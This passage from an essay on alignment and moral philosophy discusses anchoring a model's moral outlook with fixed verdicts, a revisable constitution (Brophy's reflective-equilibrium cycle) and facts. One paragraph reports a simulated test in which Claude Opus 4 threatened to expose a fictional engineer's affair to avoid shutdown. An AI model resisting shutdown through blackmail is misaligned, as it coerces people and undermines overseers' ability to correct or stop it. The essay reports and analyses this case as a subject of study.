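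A mistaken anchor spreads in the same way. If the true ranking was vaccinations, then school meals, then wells, the repair would have produced it without the anchor, but with the anchor the program gets two of the three comparisons wrong.

Fixed verdicts also help only where the rules connect them to other cases. Fixing "agony is worse than a headache" lets a program reject the exact reverse of a kind person's ranking, which a consistency check alone can't do. But if ten acts are unrelated, fixing the verdicts on three of them doesn't help the program judge the other seven. In the experiments by Canavan and colleagues, labels from easy tasks sometimes helped a method find the right concept, but not reliably. The accuracy guarantees from learning theory don't apply, because they require labels for a random sample of questions, and the fixed verdicts would be the ones people are most sure of.

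People have also been firmly convinced of terrible things, so it would be safer to make an anchor hard to change than to make it impossible to change. If the program gives an anchor a probability of 0.99, it will abandon the anchor only if that makes the combined probability of the other verdicts more than 99 times as high.

A method that fixes some verdicts in advance is no longer label-free, although a few dozen uncontroversial labels would take very little work to produce. The main difficulty is that someone has to decide which verdicts are beyond serious dispute.

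### Principles that people can revise

A developer could also anchor a model with general principles. Anthropic's constitutional AI does this with a written constitution. The model criticizes and revises its own replies in light of the principles, then trains on feedback from a model that applies them. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, thinks this resembles wide reflective equilibrium but lacks an important part. As he describes it, the principles shape the model's replies, but the replies don't lead anyone to change the principles.

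He proposes a cycle in four stages:

1. Experts and members of the public help to draft a constitution.
2. People with varied backgrounds judge how the model should behave in particular scenarios, and the developers compare these judgments with the principles.
3. The developers examine both in light of ethical theories, law, psychology and research on bias.
4. When something conflicts, they revise whichever part seems weakest, including the constitution if necessary.

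Brophy also suggests that a program could score how well the model's verdicts fit the principles, partly by detecting contradictions. A persistently bad score would lead to a human-supervised review of the constitution.

A constitution that developers can revise would help with the kind of mistake Cephalus made. If a principle about returning what you borrow led the model to recommend giving a mad friend back his weapon, the developers could change the principle. With a fixed constitution, they would have to accept the bad advice or correct each case separately.

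Brophy offers a conceptual proposal and reports no experiments, so his paper doesn't show whether the cycle would improve a model's verdicts. His main example also shows how much the cycle would depend on human judgment. In a simulated test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy describes this as a disequilibrium between the model's principles and its conduct under stress. Training the model not to blackmail people would remove the disequilibrium, but so would adding a principle that permits blackmail in self-defense. People would choose the first only because they already think blackmail is wrong.

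The danger is greater when the right answer is less obvious. Suppose a constitution includes the principle that people's lives matter equally wherever they live, but the model's verdicts persistently favor people in some countries. Reviewers could conclude that the principle was too simple. Brophy wants research on bias and cross-cultural studies to guard against such mistakes. They might, provided the reviewers count favoring people in some countries as a bias.

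He acknowledges that the comparison with human reflection has limits, because a language model doesn't endorse its principles as a person does. On his account, the designers do the real reflecting, so his proposal is a way of organizing human moral judgment, and it needs labels at every stage. It could still reduce the number of labels developers need, because one principle can cover thousands of cases.

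### Facts that bear on moral questions

Anchoring the outlook to facts comes closest to keeping the method label-free. A developer can tell a model what biologists have found about pain in fish without taking a moral position. Norman Daniels thought that the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium should have support largely independent of the moral judgments they test, and biology has such support.

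In the fishing example, a model can become consistent by giving up any of three views: that fish feel pain, that angling for sport is wrong if they do, or that angling for sport isn't wrong. If the evidence establishes that fish feel pain, the model has to give up one of the two moral views, but that fact doesn't determine which one.

Facts can rule out many bad outlooks, including a slaveholder's if it rests on false beliefs about the people he enslaves. The evidence that consistency training works is also stronger for facts, where it includes experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, than for ethics. But correcting factual errors wouldn't change Caligula's outlook or settle the mere addition paradox, where everyone already agrees about how many people there are and how well they live.

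Facts about where a moral judgment comes from can lead people to distrust it. For example, almost everyone will trust a judgment less if psychologists show that it depends on how the question was worded. Some philosophers hope to use evolutionary explanations in the same way. In 2005 Peter Singer argued that evolution helps explain why people are more reluctant to push a man off a bridge than to divert a trolley, and that we should therefore distrust the reluctance. But evolution also helps explain why people think parents should look after their children, and Singer's readers are unlikely to give up that belief. Someone has to decide which of the two explanations discredits the judgment it explains, and a developer who decides this for a model has still supplied a moral label.
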